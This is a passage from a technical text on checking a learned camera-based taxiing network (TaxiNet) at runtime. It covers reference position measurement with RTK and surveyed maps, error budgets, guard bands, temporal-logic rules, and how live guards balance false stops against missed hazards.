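Rules without history can also be stricter than the weakest assumption when the controller has a memory. If the controller averages its last five estimates, one wrong estimate at (2,2) might be harmless after four good ones but dangerous after four bad ones. The weakest assumption can allow the estimate in the first case only. The local specification has one list per true state, so it must forbid the estimate in both cases.

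In the TaxiNet model, every forbidden estimate leads directly to an unsafe state in the next step, so no violation can be dismissed on the basis of the model alone. During a run, some violations can still be dismissed because of the difference in timing. An aircraft 3 m right of the line and pointing 12° to the right moves only about 10 cm further from the line in a tenth of a second, and the next estimate can correct the mistake. At 7 m and 20°, the aircraft is already too far out to recover, but the monitor would record the same violation. An engineer with the reference measurement can tell these cases apart by storing the distance to the edge of the safe region with each verdict.

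## Measuring the true position and heading

To check TaxiNet's estimates, a monitor needs the aircraft's true cross-track error and heading error at the moment the camera takes each image. A simulator provides exact values without any measurement. Asaadi, Denney and Pai (*Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, 2020) took the true cross-track error from a flight simulator's internal variables. The positions in the public *NASA ULI Aircraft Taxi Dataset* (Katz, Corso and Chinchali, 2021) also come from a simulator. On a real aircraft, instruments must measure these values. A good satellite receiver contributes only about a centimetre of error, but errors in timing, mounting and the map can raise the total to 20 cm or more.

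### The instruments

An ordinary satellite receiver can be several metres off, so it can't reliably measure an error of 1 m. Real-time kinematic positioning (RTK) adds a second receiver, the base station, at a known point nearby. Both receivers track radio waves from the same satellites, and the base station sends its measurements to the aircraft. Satellite clock errors and most atmospheric delays affect both receivers almost equally, so they cancel when the two sets of measurements are subtracted. The aircraft's receiver then calculates the remaining distance as a whole number of wavelengths, each about 19 cm long on the main GPS frequency, plus a fraction.

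Older guidelines from the US agency NOAA give an expected accuracy for RTK of about a centimetre in each coordinate, relative to the base station. If the base station's coordinates are 10 cm off, so is every measured position of the aircraft. The *Guidelines for RTK RTN GNSS Surveying in Canada* also give centimetre precision, but only if surveyors control other errors, including poor calibration, atmospheric delays, an unfavourable arrangement of satellites, and multipath, which means signals that reach the antenna after bouncing off something, such as a terminal building or parked aircraft. A receiver can also settle on the wrong number of wavelengths and then output a steady position that is decimetres off. A rolling aircraft passes each point only once, so it can't repeat a measurement as a surveyor can. Receivers output a flag that indicates whether they have resolved the wavelengths.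 A monitor should store this flag with every frame and give no verdict on a frame that lacks it.

A single antenna measures the direction the aircraft is moving. When the aircraft turns or skids, this differs from the direction it is pointing. Two antennas measure the heading directly, even at a standstill. If they are 1 m apart and the measured position of one is off by 1 cm sideways relative to the other, the heading is off by arctan(0.01/1), or about 0.6°. At 2 m apart, the same position error puts the heading off by about 0.3°. Antennas on the wings could be 10 m apart, but wings flex. A bracket mounted 1 cm out of line has the same effect as a 1 cm measurement error, except that averaging doesn't remove it.

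Inertial units contain accelerometers and gyroscopes, which measure changes in motion hundreds of times a second without an outside signal. They fill the gaps between satellite measurements and cover short losses of signal, but their errors grow over time. A constant accelerometer error of 0.01 m/s² causes a position error of 0.5 m after 10 seconds and 18 m after a minute. A gyroscope that drifts by 10° an hour is off by only 0.17° after a minute, so an inertial unit keeps an accurate heading much longer than an accurate position.

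Surveyed markers are points on the ground with known coordinates. An engineer can park the aircraft with its nose wheel on a marker and compare the instruments' output with the known position.

External tracking measures the aircraft from the ground, independently of anything on board. In 1999 the FAA began a study of whether very large aircraft could safely use taxiways 75 feet (23 m) wide. Scholz (2003), in *Statistical Extreme Value Analysis of JFK Taxiway Centerline Deviations for 747 Aircraft*, analysed eight months of data from New York, where fixed lasers measured how far the nose and main wheels of passing 747s were from the centre-line. Each of the two taxiway segments had lasers at two locations. If an aircraft rolls straight at an angle to the line, its nose and main wheels pass a laser at the same sideways distance, so its heading has to be calculated from the difference between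 the distances measured at the two locations. The lasers give two good measurements per pass, while a camera taking ten images a second on an aircraft moving at 5 m/s takes one every half metre. Lasers like these are therefore better for checking the on-board reference than for replacing it.

### From coordinates to cross-track error

A computer calculates cross-track and heading error from the instruments' output and a surveyed map of the centre-line. For a straight line through the point (E₀, N₀), in metres east and north, with a compass bearing β, the errors of an aircraft at (E, N) with heading ψ are:

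- cross-track error: y = (E − E₀) cos β − (N − N₀) sin β
- heading error: θ = ψ − β

Both are positive to the right. On a taxiway that runs due north, β is zero and y is the distance east of the line.

The coordinates belong to the antenna, but the specification is about some other point on the aircraft. If the antenna is a metres ahead of that point and r metres to its right, the point's cross-track error is:

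y(point) = y(antenna) − a sin θ − r cos θ

Published definitions of cross-track error differ on which point of the aircraft to measure from. Asaadi and colleagues use the nose wheel. Boeing's patent *Aircraft positioning on a taxiway* uses a point below the aircraft's "centering location". *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* measures from the aircraft's long axis, which is ambiguous unless the aircraft is parallel to the line, because otherwise the distance varies along the axis. If an aircraft has 5 m between its front and back wheels and points 20° away from the line, the cross-track error differs by 1.7 m between the two. If the network's labels refer to the nose wheel and the monitor's reference to the back wheels, a perfect network would appear to break a 1.5 m error limit.

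Under this formula, any error in the map also becomes an error in the "true" state. A centre-line drawn 10 cm too far east on a northbound taxiway makes every y wrong by 10 cm. Curves cause larger errors. If the map stores a curve of 50 m radius as straight pieces 10 m long, the pieces run up to 25 cm inside the painted line and their bearing is off by up to 5.7°, about half of the 11.7° that separates "straight" from "right" in the TaxiNet classes.

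The map and the receiver also have to use the same coordinate system, which needs particular care in the United States now because the official coordinates are changing. The National Geodetic Survey (2026), which defines them, says its new system will shift horizontal positions by about 0.5 to 4 m. Test versions of the supporting products became public on 15 September 2026, according to NOAA's *Road to Modernization* (2026), and *National Spatial Reference System Updates* gives 2027 as the expected date of the production release. A team that surveyed its centre-line in the old system and later moves its base station to the new one could introduce an offset larger than TaxiNet's mean error of 1.185 m. On a straight section, only the part of the shift across the taxiway affects y, so the same mistake could ruin the record on one taxiway and go unnoticed on another.

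The date of the survey matters even within one coordinate system. A global system does not move with the continents, so the coordinates of painted lines change over time. GPS World's *Plate tectonics and NGS's new NSRS terrestrial reference frames* puts the shift between the start of 2020 and June 2026 at about 0.3 feet, or 9 cm. Coordinate systems that move with the tectonic plate avoid most of this shift.

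A simple test separates map errors from mounting errors. The crew parks the aircraft with its reference point on the painted line, reads y, then turns the aircraft round and reads y again at the same spot. Turning the aircraft swaps its left and right, so an error in the map changes sign, while an error in the antenna's measured position on the aircraft does not. For example, readings of +12 cm and −4 cm would mean a mounting error of 4 cm and a map error of 8 cm.

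### An error budget

An error budget lists each source of error and its effect on the final number. The budget below is for an aircraft that rolls at 5 m/s and points 10° away from the line, as the simulated aircraft in *SAVER* does at its start. The map error is an assumed value.

| Source | Assumption | Sideways error |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite position | RTK working normally | 1 cm |
| Timing | 0.1 s between image and measurement | 9 cm |
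| Antenna position | 3 m ahead of the reference point, measured heading 2° off | 10 cm |
| Map | centre-line 5 cm off | 5 cm |

The timing error is 5 m/s × 0.1 s × sin 10°, and the antenna error is 3 m × sin 2°. The four errors add up to 25 cm. If they were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, a typical total would be the square root of the sum of their squares, about 14 cm. But all except the satellite error can last for a whole run, so averaging thousands of frames does not remove them. The plain sum is therefore safer for judging a single frame. Two antennas 1 m apart would cut the heading error from 2° to 0.6° and the antenna error from 10 cm to 3 cm. That would lower the sum to 18 cm, a larger improvement than a better satellite receiver would give.

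Timing errors are more important than their place in the table suggests, because their effect is largest in the frames that matter most for safety. The effect is zero when the aircraft is parallel to the line, and it grows with speed and as the aircraft turns away. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* considers taxiing at 25 knots, or 12.9 m/s, where the same 0.1 s timing error gives a position error of 22 cm. In a turn at 12° per second, it also adds 1.2° to the heading error, twice as much as the antennas do. A timing error has no effect while the aircraft is parked on a marker, so detecting it requires movement. Driving past a laser at two different speeds separates it from the map error, which doesn't change with speed.

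The designer also has to decide which moment's true position to compare the estimate with, because the estimate may arrive a tenth of a second after the image is taken, when the aircraft has moved. Using the position at the time of the image tests the network alone, while using the position when the controller acts also includes the error from the delay, which affects the aircraft just as much. The right choice depends on whether the proof behind the specification already accounts for the delay.

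### Verdicts near a limit

Suppose the local specification allows a sideways error of 1.0 m, and the reference measurement r is within u = 0.2 m of the true value y. For an estimate ŷ, the real error |ŷ − y| is then at most 0.2 m larger or smaller than the measured one, |ŷ − r|. This gives three outcomes:

- up to 0.8 m measured: the estimate conforms
- above 1.2 m measured: the estimate is a violation
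- anything in between: no verdict

The guard band runs from 0.8 m to 1.2 m, on both sides of the limit. An estimate with TaxiNet's mean error would fall inside it, leaving the frame undecided. A team that finds too many undecided frames can only improve the reference measurement or derive a looser specification, because moving the limit to suit the data would break the link with the safety proof.

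The 0.2 m figure also needs a definition. If it is a hard bound on the reference error, the verdicts are certain. If it is two standard deviations of a normal distribution, the reference error exceeds 0.2 m in about one frame in twenty.

A specification with classes has limits of a different kind, because the reference measurement decides which rule applies. Near a boundary between classes, the true state could be in either class, although the monitor reads the estimate's own class exactly. An estimate conforms only if it satisfies the rules of both classes, and it is a violation only if it breaks both. Suppose the reference places an aircraft 2.6 m to the right and pointing 15° right, and the boundary is at 2.7 m. The true state could be (1,2), centre and pointing right, or (2,2), right and pointing right. The estimates (1,2), (2,0) and (2,2) satisfy both rules, and (0,0) breaks both. The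 estimate (1,0), centred and straight, is acceptable in the first state but forbidden in the second, so it gets no verdict. If the heading is also near a boundary, up to four rules apply at once. In the TaxiNet table, the lists of acceptable estimates for neighbouring states always overlap, so some estimate can always conform.

The narrower the classes, the more accurate the reference must be. The five classes in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* are 3.2 m wide, so a reference accurate to within 0.2 m identifies the class with certainty over most of that width. Asaadi and colleagues divide the central 4 m into seven classes about 0.57 m wide, and the same reference identifies the class with certainty only in the middle 0.17 m of each. The largest TaxiNet model has 101 classes, each 0.16 m wide, so this reference could never identify the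 class with certainty.

In a perception contract, the limit on the estimate depends on the true position, so the undecided range can be much wider than the measurement error. In the simplified lane-keeping vehicle from the previous section, the controller corrects one fifth of the estimated distance at each step. The lowest acceptable estimate is (y − 1.95 m)/0.2, so an error of 0.2 m in y moves it by 1.0 m. If the reference measurement of y is 1.8 m, the true position could be anywhere from 1.6 m to 2.0 m, and the lowest acceptable estimate anywhere from −1.75 m to 0.25 m. An engineer who allowed only 0.2 m on either side of the limit would declare many estimates safe that might be unsafe.

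### Errors that the labels and the reference share

The network's training labels also came from some instrument, and Boeing suggests a high-accuracy GPS unit for this. If the monitor later uses the same unit, antenna offset and map, then an error b in the setup shifts both the labels and the reference measurement from y to y + b. A well-trained network learns to output y + b too, so the monitor records zero difference while the controller holds the aircraft b metres to one side of the painted line. A bias of 0.3 m would matter little under the 8 m limit but would use up a fifth of the 1.5 m limit.

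The network does not learn every shared error this way. If the training images come from twenty taxiways, each with its own map error, they give the network little information for learning twenty separate offsets, and the errors partly cancel. The dangerous errors are the same everywhere: a wrongly measured antenna position, confusion about the reference point, or a constant delay. The network can learn a delay because an image shows which way the aircraft points, so at a constant taxiing speed it can learn to place the aircraft where it will be a tenth of a second later.

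The reference can also share the network's error if the network has adjusted it. In some versions of Boeing's design, the network's estimate corrects the aircraft's GPS position. If the corrected position is a weighted average, with weight w on the estimate and the rest on the receiver's position, the measured difference shrinks to (1 − w) times its original size. With w = 0.5, an estimate that is 1.6 m off appears to be 0.8 m off and passes a 1.0 m limit, guard band included. The monitor therefore has to read the receiver's output before any correction.

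A simple independent measurement can reveal a shared error that more data from the same setup cannot. For the parking test, the crew can measure the distance to the paint with a tape. To test the moving aircraft, they can run it past a laser a few times. A second survey by people who did not make the first map would find most map errors.

### What a receiver on the vehicle cannot measure

The method works for TaxiNet because both quantities describe the aircraft itself. Detecting an obstacle on the taxiway requires information about something outside the aircraft, and Asaadi and colleagues leave out obstacle avoidance, which they treat as a separate property. Cheng and colleagues list four ways in which an object detector can be wrong: it misses an object, detects one that isn't there, gives it the wrong class or gives it the wrong size. To recognise any of these errors, a monitor needs accurate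 information about what is really there. No instrument on a car measures whether a pedestrian is standing behind a van. A lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, may return some points from the pedestrian, but interpreting those points is itself a perception task.

Engineers have three partial answers:

| Method | What it can establish | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Equipped targets on a test track | Position of a dummy or second vehicle to within centimetres | Covers only the objects that someone equipped and the situations that someone staged |
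| Roadside sensors | Objects that the vehicle's own sensors can't see | Covers one site, and usually relies on learned perception too |
| Later labelling by people | Objects on ordinary roads, including their class | Takes time, and labellers can't mark what no sensor recorded |

A closed track is the best place to count false detections, because it is the only place where an engineer can be nearly certain that nothing besides the target is present. The target's receiver gives the position of only a single point, and the engineer must add the target's outline. Roadside sensors cover the scene from a different angle than the vehicle's sensors, so one obstacle is less likely to hide a person from both. The roadside measurements must use the same clock and map as the vehicle's, so the error budget applies to them too.

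A labeller working after the run can use later frames, which no live method can do. A shape that is unrecognisable at 60 m may clearly be a cyclist two seconds later, and the labeller can go back and mark the earlier frames. But a labeller who works from the same camera images is limited by what the camera captured, so a person in dark clothes at night may be missing from both the detections and the labels.

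### Checks that need no reference measurement

Without a reference measurement, a monitor can only check for signs of error. The estimate-only monitor from the previous section does this with a model of the vehicle. Others use a second sensor, the laws of motion, the network's internals, or statistics from earlier runs.

A second sensor is the closest substitute. *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (2024) describes a model car with separate learned perception for camera and lidar, and a monitor that compares their lists of objects. The team calibrated both sensors to the car's rear axle so that the lists could be compared. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, describes similar work with a lidar, and with a second camera that exposes missed detections. It finds such checks powerful but mostly limited to tasks with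 a geometric part. For example, a lidar can confirm that something is there, but generally not what a sign means.

Agreement between the two sensors means less when they can fail together, as is also true of a camera and a satellite receiver. If each sensor misses one pedestrian in a hundred for unrelated reasons, both miss the same pedestrian once in 10,000 cases. If half of each sensor's misses have a shared cause, such as heavy rain, both miss about one in 200. When the sensors disagree, comparing them doesn't show which one is wrong, but a reference measurement would.

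Checks over time compare successive position estimates, which should be close together because vehicles can't jump. At 5 m/s and 35° from the line, an aircraft moves less than 0.3 m sideways in a tenth of a second. If two estimates made a tenth of a second apart differ by 2 m sideways, at least one is badly wrong. The check has to use the network's raw output, because designs such as Boeing's combine each new estimate with earlier ones, which smooths out the jumps. Neither raw nor smoothed output lets the check detect a steady error, such as placing the aircraft 3 m too far left in every frame.

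Checks on the network's internals examine how it arrived at an output. The simplest uses the probability a classifier assigns to its own answer, but this check is unreliable. Cheng and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, then showed it 10,000 pictures of clothing. It assigned a digit a probability of at least 0.95 for about 4,000 of them. Another method records which artificial neurons are active for each training image and flags any new image that produces a pattern unlike those recorded.

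The check on TaxiNet looks for patterns that accompany mistakes. Pasareanu's *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* describes how a tool called Prophecy learns these patterns from labelled images, as rules such as "one neuron is zero and another is positive". Of the 11,108 images, 9,125 passed the check, and the network was only slightly more accurate on these than on the full set. The network gave the wrong heading class for 3,333 images, and the check rejected only about a third of them. It also rejected some 840 images whose heading class was right. The check may be worthwhile for a system that can take another picture, but passing it is weak evidence that a particular estimate is correct.

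Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, predict a network's errors from the conditions it works in. Their monitor learns human-readable rules that link weather, type of street, time of day and image contrast to past mistakes. For example, a rule might link clear days on city streets to few mistakes. Such a monitor can warn that a network is working in poor conditions, but it can't distinguish a good estimate from a bad one made in the same conditions.

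Two papers from May 2026 use learned representations to check temporal rules, such as "the gripper never drops the object before it reaches the box". A trained network called an encoder turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and similar scenes get similar embeddings. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines a condition by a reference picture. The condition counts as met when the embedding of the current image is close enough to the picture's embedding. In 100 simulated drives by a small vehicle, simple rules of this kind gave the same answer as rules on the true state in over 96% of cases. That figure overstates how well the method detects goals, because the vehicle is seldom at any given goal, so "no" is usually right. With the standard threshold for reaching a goal, the monitor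 detected 83% of the moments when the condition held. A more cautious threshold raised this to 93%, but the share of positive answers that were correct fell from 87% to 79%. On recordings of real robots, the monitor got the order of steps right in four of five episodes. Kapoor and colleagues warn that the method depends on whether the encoder separates the relevant situations. There is no particular reason to expect an encoder to separate an aircraft 1.4 m from the line from one 1.6 m away, so the method suits conditions like "holding the object" better than a limit in metres.

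Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, measure in physical units the margin by which a rule is met. For a rule such as "for the last three seconds, the car was at least 2 m from the pedestrian", the margin is the smallest value of distance minus 2 m over that time. Their monitor predicts the margin from images and subtracts an allowance for prediction error, which gives a lower bound that holds with a chosen probability. One version predicts only the current distance and stores the history, and it gave tighter bounds for short periods. Another predicts the smallest value over the whole period directly, and its bounds were up to four times tighter for long periods. Both versions' bounds held with the chosen probability on recorded Waymo driving data. A single calibration covers any combination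 of the basic rules with "and" and "or", so an operator can change the specification without retraining.

These monitors need a reference measurement only before they operate. The allowance comes from calibration runs in which the true state is known, and the guarantee covers only new runs of the same kind. The method, conformal prediction, sorts the errors from n calibration runs from smallest to largest and, for 95% reliability, uses the error at position 0.95(n + 1), rounded up. This requires at least 19 runs. If the distances in those runs came from a reference sensor with an uncertainty of 0.2 m, the bound has to drop by another 0.2 m.

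## Running the check and responding to a violation

Once a team has a list of permitted estimates for each true state and a reference measurement of known uncertainty, a computer can check every frame of a run for violations. The same check may lead to a response within a second, when a live guard slows or stops the aircraft, or to one that takes weeks, when engineers withdraw a claim about the network and change the system.

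### The procedure for one image

```
for each camera image:
    t = time at which the camera took the image
    e = network's raw estimate for that image
    if there is no valid reference measurement within 0.1 s on each side of t:
        verdict = undecided
    else:
        r = reference position and heading, interpolated to t
        (y, θ) = cross-track and heading error, from r and the map
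        S = every true state within the reference uncertainty of (y, θ)
        if the rules permit e for every state in S:    verdict = met
        else if the rules forbid e for every state in S: verdict = violated
        else:                                          verdict = undecided
    log the image, t, r, e, the verdict, the distance to the edge of the
        safe region, speed, light, weather and software versions
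```

The reference sensor and the camera rarely measure at the same instant. If the receiver gives ten positions a second, the monitor can interpolate in a straight line between the positions before and after the image. This adds only about a millimetre of error, even in the aircraft's tightest turn at 5 m/s. Using the nearest position instead could introduce a timing error of 0.05 s, or about 4 cm sideways for an aircraft pointing 10° away from the line. Interpolation has to wait for the next position, so a live verdict arrives up to 0.1 s late, but this delay doesn't matter if the monitor only records.

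The set S usually contains a single state. Near a limit it contains several, and "undecided" then marks the guard band described in the previous section. The monitor should also return "undecided" when the true state has no rule, such as left of the line and pointing right in the TaxiNet model, and log the reason. Nobody should later count undecided frames as met, because a receiver losing its signal beside a terminal building would then seem to improve the network's record there.

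A team can use the stored images to try a new network or a corrected specification on old runs without moving an aircraft. Replay tests only single frames, because a network with different estimates would have steered the aircraft elsewhere and the camera would have taken different images. The monitor should also log light and weather for the frames that met the specification, because otherwise the team can't tell whether forty violations in fog came from fifty foggy frames or fifty thousand.

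### A rule over time

A frame-by-frame rule counts one wrong estimate as a violation, although the aircraft hardly moves before the next estimate arrives. A rule over time can ignore errors that end quickly. Engineers often write such rules in signal temporal logic (STL), a notation for conditions on measured quantities over time. Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković (2025), in *RTAMT*, describe a program that turns an STL formula into a monitor. With the 1.0 m limit from the previous section, a formula could be:

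H O[0, 0.2 s] ( |ŷ − y| < 1.0 m )

H means "at every moment so far", and O[0, 0.2 s] means "at some moment in the last 0.2 seconds". At ten frames a second, those 0.2 seconds contain three frames, so the rule fails only if three frames in a row have an error of 1.0 m or more.

An STL formula also has a robustness value, the margin by which the measurements meet the rule. A negative value means that they break it. For a single frame, the margin is 1.0 m minus the error. O takes the largest margin in its window, because one good frame is enough. H takes the smallest value over the whole run, because every window has to pass. Here are ten invented frames:

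| Frame | Error | Margin | Largest margin in the last three frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 m | 0.7 m | 0.7 m |
| 2 | 0.4 m | 0.6 m | 0.7 m |
| 3 | 0.2 m | 0.8 m | 0.8 m |
| 4 | 1.6 m | −0.6 m | 0.8 m |
| 5 | 1.4 m | −0.4 m | 0.8 m |
| 6 | 0.5 m | 0.5 m | 0.5 m |
| 7 | 0.3 m | 0.7 m | 0.7 m |
| 8 | 0.6 m | 0.4 m | 0.7 m |
| 9 | 0.4 m | 0.6 m | 0.7 m |
| 10 | 0.2 m | 0.8 m | 0.8 m |

The frame-by-frame rule has a robustness of −0.6 m, the smallest number in the margin column, so the run violates it. The rule over time has a robustness of +0.5 m, the smallest number in the last column, so the run meets it. If the error in frame 6 had been 1.3 m, the largest margin in frames 4 to 6 would have been −0.3 m and the run would have violated both rules. A reference uncertainty of 0.2 m would not change any of these verdicts, because it shifts each margin by at most 0.2 m and taking the largest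 or smallest of several margins can't increase the shift.

Two bad frames are tolerable here because even full steering in the wrong direction turns the aircraft by only about 2.4° in 0.2 seconds. However, the rule would always pass a network that repeated a pattern of two bad frames and one good one, even though two thirds of its estimates would be wrong. Yamaguchi and colleagues mention an extension of STL with averages over time, which could limit how often errors occur. The rule also doesn't limit the size of a brief error. Like any rule that ignores short violations, it needs its own safety proof.

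*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* allows short, infrequent violations of its rules because the monitor would otherwise raise too many false alarms. In one example, the aircraft must not be far to the right and pointing right for more than 10 consecutive seconds. On TaxiNet's taxiway, that would often be too long. An aircraft that starts 2.7 m right of the line and rolls at 5 m/s leaves the taxiway within 10 seconds if it holds a heading more than about 6° to the right. The time a rule allows must therefore depend on the vehicle's speed and the space available, as well as the number of false alarms.

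A conditional rule can also pass on a run where its condition is never met. Suppose a rule requires the network to place the aircraft right of the line whenever it is actually more than 2.7 m to the right. If the aircraft never gets further than 1.7 m to the right, the rule holds with a robustness of at least 1.0 m, although the run contains no evidence about estimates near the edge. RTAMT supports an extension that separates a component's inputs from its outputs, here the true position from the estimate. For this run it would give an output robustness of plus infinity, meaning that no estimate could have broken the rule.

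### Finding the part that failed

Perception is only one place where a fault can start. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested whether separate STL rules could locate a fault in a simulated Toyota service robot that moves at up to 0.22 m/s indoors. They wrote one rule for the whole robot and one for each of its three main parts:

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Whole robot | Its true position stays more than 0.3 m from obstacles, other moving agents and prohibited areas |
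| Perception | Each perceived position comes within 0.1 m of the true one at least once in every 5 seconds |
| Planner | The planned path stays more than 0.2 m from every perceived obstacle |
| Controller | The robot comes close enough to the planned path at least once in every 5 seconds |

The planner's rule uses perceived obstacles, so a perception error alone does not violate it. If perception puts a desk in the wrong place and the planner avoids that place, the perception rule is violated but the planner's rule is not. Checking the rules for perception and for the whole robot requires true positions, which the simulator supplied.

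The team then injected a fault into the planner by cutting off its path search and giving it wrong waypoints, and the robot hit a desk. The planner violated its rule first, and then the robot as a whole violated its own, while the other rules held. The check correctly pointed to the planner, but this result comes from only one injected fault. Yamaguchi and colleagues claim only that the method identifies a suspected cause, because a failure in one part does not always make the whole system fail.

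The order in which the rules fail can also mislead an engineer about the cause. The perception rule allows an error to last 5 seconds, so if a perception error caused a collision after 3 seconds, the rule for the whole robot would fail first. The robot covers at most 1.1 m in 5 seconds, but an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s covers 25 m. An engineer who copied the robot's time limit would often learn of a perception fault only after the aircraft had left the taxiway. Computing time is a much smaller problem, because RTAMT's slowest version needs about 0.5 ms per sample and a camera that takes ten images a second leaves 100 ms between frames.

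The same approach would work for TaxiNet, which has no planner. One rule would compare the estimate with the reference measurement, another would check that the controller gives the correct command for the estimate, and a third would check that the aircraft moves as commanded. If the aircraft leaves the taxiway while all three rules hold, the specification is probably at fault, as in the slow departure described earlier.

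### A live guard for taxiing

Collins Aerospace built its guard on Deep Taxi, Boeing's platform for autonomous taxiing, and tested it with a simulated defect in the network. Cofer describes how the three conventional monitors estimate the cross-track error. The satellite monitor adds up the velocity from the GPS receiver, the vision monitor uses edge and pattern detection, and the inertial monitor adds up measured accelerations. The vision monitor takes over when GPS drops out or has the larger estimated error.

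The guard then chooses between the commands normal, slow and halt, based on the aircraft's current position and where it would stop if it braked now. Suppose the aircraft is 6 m right of the line, points 10° to the right and brakes at 1 m/s². From 5 m/s, it rolls another 12.5 m and stops 8.2 m from the line, just off the taxiway. From 2.5 m/s, it rolls 3.1 m and stops 6.5 m from the line. Slowing down early therefore avoids some later halts and gives the network time to improve its estimate.

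Cofer's team used formal specifications to generate the software that selects the monitor and the command, with a proof of correctness. The proof covers the choice of command, but the command can still be unsafe if that choice was based on a wrong position.

The team tested the guard with deliberately badly trained networks. One was trained on morning images and run at 16:00, and the other was trained only on afternoon images and run at 12:00. The guard intervened both times. Cofer presents these tests as demonstrations and doesn't report how many runs there were or how many stops were unnecessary. The tests are good evidence that the guard can handle a grossly wrong network, but they don't show how often it would miss a hazard or stop a healthy aircraft.

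The guard's own errors limit what it can do. An ordinary receiver measures velocity much more precisely than position, but adding up velocity to get position also adds up any constant error. Assuming the sideways velocity is off by 5 cm/s, the position is off by 0.5 m after 10 seconds and 3 m after a minute. After three minutes, about the length of a simulated taxi in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, it is off by 9 m, more than the distance from the centre-line to the edge. An error of half a degree in the runway's bearing has a similar effect, adding about 4 cm/s to the sideways velocity error when the aircraft taxis at 5 m/s.

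If the guard allows for this drift, it stops aircraft that are in no danger. For example, if the guard halts an aircraft when its estimated distance from the line plus the possible drift reaches the limit, an aircraft that stays 1 m from the line would halt after 140 seconds under the 8 m limit and after 10 seconds under the 1.5 m limit. A guard that ignored the drift would avoid these stops but could let an aircraft roll off the edge. Resets from the vision monitor keep the drift small, but each one copies the vision monitor's error into the GPS position. Slowing down makes the position more certain only if a reset arrives in the meantime.

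The same drift makes the satellite monitor a poor reference for the network's estimates. At 5 cm/s, the monitor's error exceeds the 0.2 m uncertainty assumed in the previous section after 4 seconds. A team that also wants to check the estimates therefore needs a measured position, for example from RTK.

*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) adapts a check from satellite navigation to a camera. A GPS receiver that tracks more satellites than it needs can test whether their signals are all consistent with one position. In the landing system, the network outputs an uncertainty for each feature it detects in the image, and the monitor applies a version of the GPS test to the position computed from those features. The test should detect a single misplaced feature, but if an error shifted all the features consistently, they would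 still pass, and detecting the error would require a reference measurement.

### How often a monitor stops the aircraft

Cofer's team aimed to keep the aircraft on the runway and to minimise unnecessary stops. A stationary aircraft blocks other traffic, and operators may switch off a guard that stops the aircraft too often.

Păsăreanu and colleagues computed the probability that the TaxiNet monitor that uses only estimates would raise an alarm within a given number of steps. They did this for two versions of the network, adding the measured error probabilities to their model and analyzing it with PRISM, a model checker for probabilistic systems. In both cases the probability tends to 1 as the run gets longer, but much more slowly for the more accurate network.

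The probabilities in the paper's appendix can be used to calculate how soon an alarm is likely. When the modelled aircraft starts on the centre-line, pointing straight, at least one alarm has occurred in 8% of runs after two steps, 49% after ten, 75% after twenty and 97% after fifty. After the first few steps, the chance of an alarm settles at about 7% per step.

Any constant chance p per step leads to the same outcome in the long run, because the probability of at least one alarm in n steps is

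1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Reducing p from 7% to 1% would mean that half the runs have had an alarm after about 69 steps instead of about 10. At one step every 2.6 seconds, the slowest pace considered earlier, a three-minute taxi has about 70 steps. If the monitor may interrupt only one such taxi in a hundred, p must be at most about 1 in 7,000. These calculations assume that errors in successive steps are independent. If errors cluster, more taxis finish without an alarm at the same average error rate.

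Since every forbidden estimate leads directly to an unsafe state in the model, the probability of an alarm is also the probability that the model aircraft would break a limit without the monitor. By this calculation, almost no three-minute taxi would end safely, which does not fit the nine safe trips in the more detailed simulation. A real monitor built from the coarse model would therefore probably stop many aircraft that were in no danger. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that developers use the calculation to judge how restrictive a monitor is, and here it shows that this monitor would need a better model before it could control an aircraft.

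### False stops and missed hazards

A designer can reduce false stops by requiring an error to last for several frames before the guard acts, but the guard then responds later to a real hazard. The table shows both effects for a three-minute taxi with 1,800 frames, assuming 5% of the estimates exceed the error limit. The second column assumes that errors in different frames are unrelated, and the third assumes that an error continues into the next frame 80% of the time. The last column shows how far an aircraft travelling at 5 m/s and at 20° to the line moves sideways between the first bad frame and the alarm.

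| Bad frames in a row before an alarm | Alarms, unrelated errors | Alarms, lasting errors | Sideways movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 | 18 | 0 m |
| 2 | 4.3 | 14 | 0.17 m |
| 3 | 0.2 | 12 | 0.34 m |
| 10 | almost none | 2.4 | 1.5 m |

Waiting for a third bad frame removes nearly all alarms from unrelated errors but leaves two-thirds of those from lasting ones. A shadow across the line affects many frames in a row, so the third column is probably closer to real operation. The average error rate is 5% in both columns, so it doesn't help a team choose the number of frames. The team should first measure how long its network's errors last.

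The number of bad frames the guard waits for can also depend on the aircraft's position. An aircraft that points 20° away from the line has to be within about 6.6 m of it to recover. If the guard waits for ten bad frames, the aircraft can move 1.5 m in the meantime, so it must be within about 5 m when the error starts. A guard could wait that long near the centre to avoid false stops, and act on the first bad frame near the edge, where a delay is dangerous.

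The same choice arises with undecided frames. A guard will stop too often if it treats them as violations, and may miss a hazard if it treats them as passes. The slow command is a reasonable compromise because it allows time for a clear verdict and is less disruptive than a halt.

The guard also needs rules for returning to normal. In Cofer's design, another monitor checks whether the current image resembles the network's training data, and a match can end a temporary slowdown or halt. A match is weak evidence that the network has recovered, given how many wrong estimates passed the internal check on TaxiNet. Before resorting to a fallback, the NASA monitor in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* can switch to a second network that works better in the current conditions, for example when dirt covers a certain part of the camera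 lens. A rule limits how often it may switch, since alternating between two steering signals could also cause problems.

### Safety performance indicators

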